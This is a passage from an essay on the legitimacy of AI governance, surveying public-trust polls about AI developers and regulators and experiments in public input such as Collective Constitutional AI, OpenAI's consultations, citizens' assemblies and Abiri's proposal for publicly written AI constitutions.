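The phrase about social systems, however, implies that other governments should not consider how China's leaders came to power or who can remove them. Chinese citizens can't vote them out, the national legislature has never rejected a bill from the government, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. China has detailed rules on what AI companies may do, but no independent body can enforce them against the state. Outsiders should be modest about the details. Rost, for example, left China out of his comparison because he couldn't read the regulations in Chinese. But foreigners have less reason to trust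 a government's promises about AI when nobody at home can make it keep them.

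## Whom the public trusts, and attempts to ask it

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries versions of the question of who should control AI, though nobody has held a worldwide vote on it. Some companies and governments have also asked members of the public what AI systems should do. These consultations are more ambitious than the polls, which measure perceived legitimacy, because an AI company that let the public decide something important would have a better claim to actual legitimacy.

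### Trust in the builders

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published one of the first detailed surveys in 2019, based on interviews with 2,000 American adults in 2018. About half had confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and about half had confidence in the US military to do so. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such studies, reports that government institutions ranked below technology companies.

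University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) asked people how much confidence they had in organisations to "develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Between 78% and 88% had moderate to high confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations. For big technology companies, the figure was 64% in advanced economies and 84% in emerging ones. For national governments, it was 58% in advanced economies and 65% in emerging ones.

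These percentages include everyone who chose "moderate", the middle of five answers, so they make public confidence look stronger than it is. They are also averages across countries with very different results. Over 90% of people in China, Nigeria and India had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, but only 46% in New Zealand did.

Americans have become warier of AI. In February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in their government to regulate it effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Gallup found that 47% of Americans under 30 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* measures net trust, the share of Americans who trust a group to use AI responsibly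 minus the share who distrust it. AI companies scored minus 14 and the federal government minus 28, the lowest of all. Net trust in AI companies was plus 11 among people earning over $100,000 and minus 22 among those earning under $50,000.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that organises public consultations on technology, found that 55% of people trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust the companies behind them. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% trust chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. It is strange to trust a chatbot more than the company behind it, since the company decides how the chatbot behaves and can change it overnight. People may judge the chatbot by whether it helped them recently and the company by what they read in the news.

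Some may also prefer a machine because they think the people in charge are corrupt or useless. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, call this a "substitution pathway" to liking AI. In the alternative, a "stewardship pathway", people like AI because they trust institutions to manage it. The paper's data can't show which pathway applies to whom. The difference matters in politics because a government could read enthusiasm for AI as confidence in its leadership when it reflects distrust.

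### Trust in the rule-makers

The best international comparison of trust in AI regulators comes from the survey for Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 28,333 adults outside the United States, plus samples of Americans. Interviewers asked people about their trust in their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, reports the results for people's own countries, and Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports the rest.

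| Regulator | Trust it | Don't trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| The EU | 53% | 34% |
| The United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Each figure is the median of 25 countries, so Greece counts as much as India, as it does in the UN General Assembly. In India 89% of people trust their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22% in Greece. The EU's large lead over the United States and China partly reflects the choice of countries, since ten of the 25 are European. Majorities in Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia also trust the EU, but only about a third or fewer do in Mexico, Argentina and Brazil.

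Small differences in what pollsters ask can change the results. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in both countries trust their own government most and the rival government least, with technology firms in between. But Morning Consult found that Americans trust the federal government less than technology companies. These results may be compatible, because Li asked about governing AI and Morning Consult asked about using it. An American could want the federal government to regulate AI without wanting it to operate AI systems.

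Being good at AI does not earn a country much trust either. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. In 11 of those countries a clear majority believed that China had overtaken the United States in AI, but The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that this did not make China the most trusted. This counts against the hope that the world will accept whichever country builds powerful AI first.

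### When people have to choose

Most people say yes when asked whether they want a particular kind of rule on AI. In the Melbourne survey, 76% wanted international laws on AI, 69% wanted their government or existing regulators to regulate it, and 65% wanted the industry to do so, so many respondents must have agreed to all three.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war, and had to choose one from each pair. One proposal might promote innovation and leave enforcement to companies within one country, while the other put safety first under an international agreement between governments. Because the features varied from pair to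 pair, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They preferred government regulation to company self-regulation by only about three points, and international rules to national ones by about the same. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the world's main approaches to AI are systematically out of line with what citizens want. Their conclusion is convincing on safety, especially in the United States, where the public's preference for it was among the strongest. It's less convincing on who should govern, because a three-point gap means that many people chose the other way.

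Countries also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. People in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies to regulation by government. Brazilians, Germans, Indians, South Africans and Britons preferred international rules, but the Chinese preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that would matter most to a joint AI project.

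Americans don't agree on who should supervise AI at home either. In August 2026 Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reported that 23% of people chose a federal agency like the FDA to monitor AI safety, the most popular option. An industry coalition got 18%, an international board of industry experts 13%, and 20% weren't sure. But 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development, which suggests that people are surer about that than about who should be in charge of it. The non-profit's online sample of 1,000 adults wasn't random, so the exact figures could be some way off.

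None of these pollsters asked about the Forum, so there is no comparable figure for how many people would trust it with a role in governing AI.

### The people at the meetings and everybody else

The closest evidence concerns other global institutions. In *The elite–citizen gap in international organization legitimacy*, Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues (2021) compared the general public with elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The elites held leading positions in business, government bureaucracies, political parties, the media, research and civil society. Both groups answered questions in 2017–2019 about their confidence in the UN, the World Bank, the IMF, the WTO, the World Health Organization and the International Criminal Court.

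Elites had more confidence than citizens in all six organisations. The gap appeared for all six kinds of elite and in four of the five countries, the exception being the Philippines. So executives liking free trade, or one institution being unpopular, can't fully explain it.

Dellmuth and colleagues trace the gap to four differences between the groups:

- Elites have more education and money, so they tend to gain more from open borders.
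- They hold different political values.
- They are more likely to feel attached to the world as a whole as well as to their own country.
- They have more trust in institutions at home, and people seem to extend this trust to the international bodies that their governments help to run.

These explanations suggest that better publicity wouldn't close the gap. A factory worker who lost his job to foreign competition may understand the WTO well and still distrust it. Elites have reservations too. *Elite attitudes and the future of global governance*, by Scholte, Verhaegen and Tallberg, found that elites considerably support international institutions but have only "a certain degree of confidence" in them.

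*Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) found no long-term decline in citizens' belief in the legitimacy of international organisations. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* reports a notable fall in trust in the UN from 2024 to 2025, but trust in companies, governments, charities and science fell too, and a single year's change isn't enough to establish a trend.

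Lundgren and Tallberg found that, on AI, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs gave safety less priority over innovation than other people did. This group also favoured government over company control more strongly. Such people at Davos could sincerely agree on how fast AI should spread and still misjudge what the wider public would accept.

### Why trust can be wrong

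People can trust an institution without good grounds, and on AI many have very little information on which to base their trust. In the Melbourne survey, 83% knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of any, although the EU's AI Act had come into force there a few months earlier.

People don't know much about AI policy, so they seem to rely on more general attitudes. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries about whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and the best predictor of their answers was optimism about science and technology in general. Trust in regulators also follows party loyalty. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the American government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. In between, the presidency passed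 from a Democrat to a Republican. Some Democrats may have had good reasons for the change, since Trump opposes federal regulation of AI, but knowledge of his regulators is unlikely to explain the whole shift among Republicans.

British courts provide an example of misplaced trust. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Horizon had serious faults, but the Post Office was a respected public institution, and courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone showed otherwise. A survey in 2005 might well have found high trust in the Post Office, but it would not have shown whether the Post Office deserved that trust.

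Distrust of the Forum can also be mistaken. In 2020 Klaus Schwab and the future King Charles launched the Great Reset, a rather vague plan for rebuilding economies after the pandemic. Conspiracy theorists falsely claimed that the Forum had planned the pandemic to take control of the world. Many cite the slogan "you'll own nothing and be happy" as the Forum's real goal. The slogan comes from a 2016 Forum video of predictions for 2030, which drew on an essay by the Danish politician Ida Auken. She has said that she was describing a possible future, not her utopia. In 2023 a story spread that the Forum wanted AI to rewrite the Bible. It distorted remarks by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who doesn't work for the Forum and had speculated that AI might one day write a holy book.

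Such stories reach many people. In 2022 the pollster Abacus Data asked Canadians whether the Forum was a group of global elites with a secretive strategy to impose their ideas on the world, and about a fifth thought it was. The result is hard to interpret because the wording might also have drawn agreement from people who merely disliked executives and ministers meeting in private, a reasonable objection in the case of the executives. The false stories make it harder to hold the Forum to account, because it can more easily dismiss a fair question about what its partners pay when the previous questioner accused it of starting a pandemic.

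The sensible aim is therefore trust that matches what an institution has shown it can do. Flanders and Nungsari cite work by Busuioc and Maggetti that argues for this and against treating more trust as good in itself, as governments are often tempted to do. In the 33 countries covered by the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), more than four in ten people think AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer are confident that governments will put safeguards in place. A ministry could respond with better safeguards or with an advertising campaign, and either might raise confidence in the next survey.

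### A constitution with a thousand contributors

Asking people what AI should do avoids some of these problems, because they can answer from their own values without knowing how a regulator works. The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) carried out in 2023.

The experiment built on a method that Anthropic already used. In Constitutional AI, the company writes a list of principles in ordinary language, such as a rule against answers that are racist or dangerous. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and the company uses these choices to train it further. Employees had written the original list, partly from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment was meant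 to test what would happen if the public wrote it.

About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so a typical participant voted on only a few dozen statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then kept statements with strong support in both groups, removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and rewrote the results as instructions a model could use.

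About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making AI work for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two small models, one on each list. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, particularly on disability and physical appearance. The two models had similar political leanings.

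This was an achievement, because it showed that a company can use the views of ordinary people to train a model without making it worse. But keeping only statements that both groups like removes the ones they disagree on, which are where a political decision is most needed. Participants proposed that AI should put the common good above individual liberty, and also the reverse. Neither statement was included, so the model got no guidance from the public on what to do when a user's wishes conflict with other people's interests.

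Anthropic also kept the final say. Anthropic and CIP chose the country, the website, the level of support a statement needed and the final wording. The model trained on the public's principles was a research model and didn't replace Claude. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, which its employees wrote with comments from outside experts.

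### OpenAI's grants and Facebook's votes

In 2023 OpenAI tried to encourage a variety of methods by offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One of the winning teams asked Americans which values ChatGPT should follow when someone wanted advice on a subject such as abortion, then asked them which of those values were wiser. OpenAI reported that the teams had struggled to reach people without good internet access, and that participants often changed their minds. It created a small team to continue the work.

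OpenAI made a more direct attempt in August 2025, when it asked over 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages, postponed some changes and rejected others. It published its decisions, an improvement on most consultations, but nobody could have overruled them.

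From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to obey the result if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 it proposed ending these votes. About 670,000 people voted on the proposal, and nearly nine in ten opposed it. But Facebook had around a billion users, so turnout was under 0.1%, and the company abolished the votes. Facebook had followed its own rules, but those rules required about 300 million people to vote on a website's terms of service, which almost nobody reads, and allowed the company to end the system when it became a nuisance. An AI company could also stop consulting the public at any time, because consultations lack the kind of legal protection that California's agreement with OpenAI gives to the Foundation's powers.

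### Dialogues and citizens' assemblies

CIP has since made its consultations regular and much more international. In 2025 it held seven rounds of Global Dialogues with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. Participants answer questions through an AI tool that also collects their reasons, and CIP publishes the data for anyone to use. CIP describes its samples as globally representative, but this is only loosely true because roughly a quarter of the world's people are offline and can't take part.

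The results are more like a good survey than a decision. CIP offers them as "actionable signals" for policymakers and developers, who can choose whether to act on them. For example, 73% of participants supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI, but no company has to change a product as a result.

A citizens' assembly consults fewer people but gives them more time. The organisers choose members by lottery, adjusting for things such as age and education, and pay for experts to brief them before they deliberate. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's council of ministers, brought together 60 randomly selected people over three weekends to discuss AI. They presented their recommendations in April, after governments had settled the content of the EU's AI Act and the European Parliament had approved it. The members may have influenced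 later policy, but they were too late to shape the Act.

Ireland consulted the public better when it reconsidered its constitutional ban on abortion. In 2016 and 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered the ban and recommended removing it. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed. The 99 citizens had no mandate, but they didn't need one because elected politicians and then the voters made the decision. No company's public consultation on AI has had a stage in which elected politicians and voters decide.

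### Public Constitutional AI

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the law professor Gilad Abiri wants to take the constitutional analogy seriously. He thinks private constitutions for AI are a promising start but can't make AI legitimate, for two reasons. The first, which he calls the opacity deficit, is that people can't see why an AI system reached a particular decision, so they can't properly judge or contest it. A published list of principles helps them understand the system in general, but not why it refused somebody a loan.

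The second is the political community deficit. A judge shares a language, a history and institutions with the people in her court, and they can argue with her about what their common rules mean. An AI model belongs to no such community. Abiri says that when Anthropic writes the model's principles, it is in effect asking everyone to trust it with political choices on their behalf. Even perfectly wise principles would have this defect, because the public they affect would have had no part in writing them.

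Abiri's remedy is for each political community to write its own AI constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Companies would be required, or at least given strong incentives, to train every frontier model operating in that jurisdiction on its constitution. This would cover private chatbots as well as government systems. The proposal also includes AI courts and a system for checking compliance. Abiri describes it as a thought experiment that depends on AI changing power relationships dramatically and on the training doing what its developers claim.

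One objection to having the public write the principles is that the people who turn up for hearings have time and strong opinions, and even in a lottery most of those invited say no. Another is that a national majority could write principles that harm a minority. Random selection reduces the first problem, and courts that protect basic rights reduce the second, as they do for ordinary laws. Neither helps foreigners, because if Americans wrote the constitution for models that people also use in Nigeria, Nigerian users would be no better represented than they are now.

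The public can help make some decisions about AI without technical expertise. The 1,000 people who wrote principles for Anthropic's experiment didn't need to understand machine learning, any more than jurors need to be pathologists. But their principles concerned how a chatbot should talk to people. Deciding whether a model that can break into computers is safe enough to release requires technical evidence, and a few weekends of briefings can't replace it. A public body could decide how much risk to accept for which benefits, and leave specialists to measure the risk.

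Cost is a weak objection to holding an assembly. France's citizens' convention on climate, with 150 members meeting over nine months, cost more than €5 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The larger expense comes afterwards, when companies have to adapt and test their models for each jurisdiction. They would do it for the United States or the EU. If Rwanda adopted a constitution written by its citizens, a company might decide that the market wasn't worth the trouble, and Rwandans would have to choose between their principles and the product. Small countries could avoid this by writing a constitution together, though each would have less say in it.

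The most serious danger is that governments would adopt the requirement but leave out the public. China already requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and its citizens didn't write that rule. Abiri's plan differs only in that ordinary people would draft the text and courts would apply it. Without both, the government would have the legal power to set the values of every chatbot in the country. A country without independent courts would do better to leave those values to several competing companies, even though nobody elected them.
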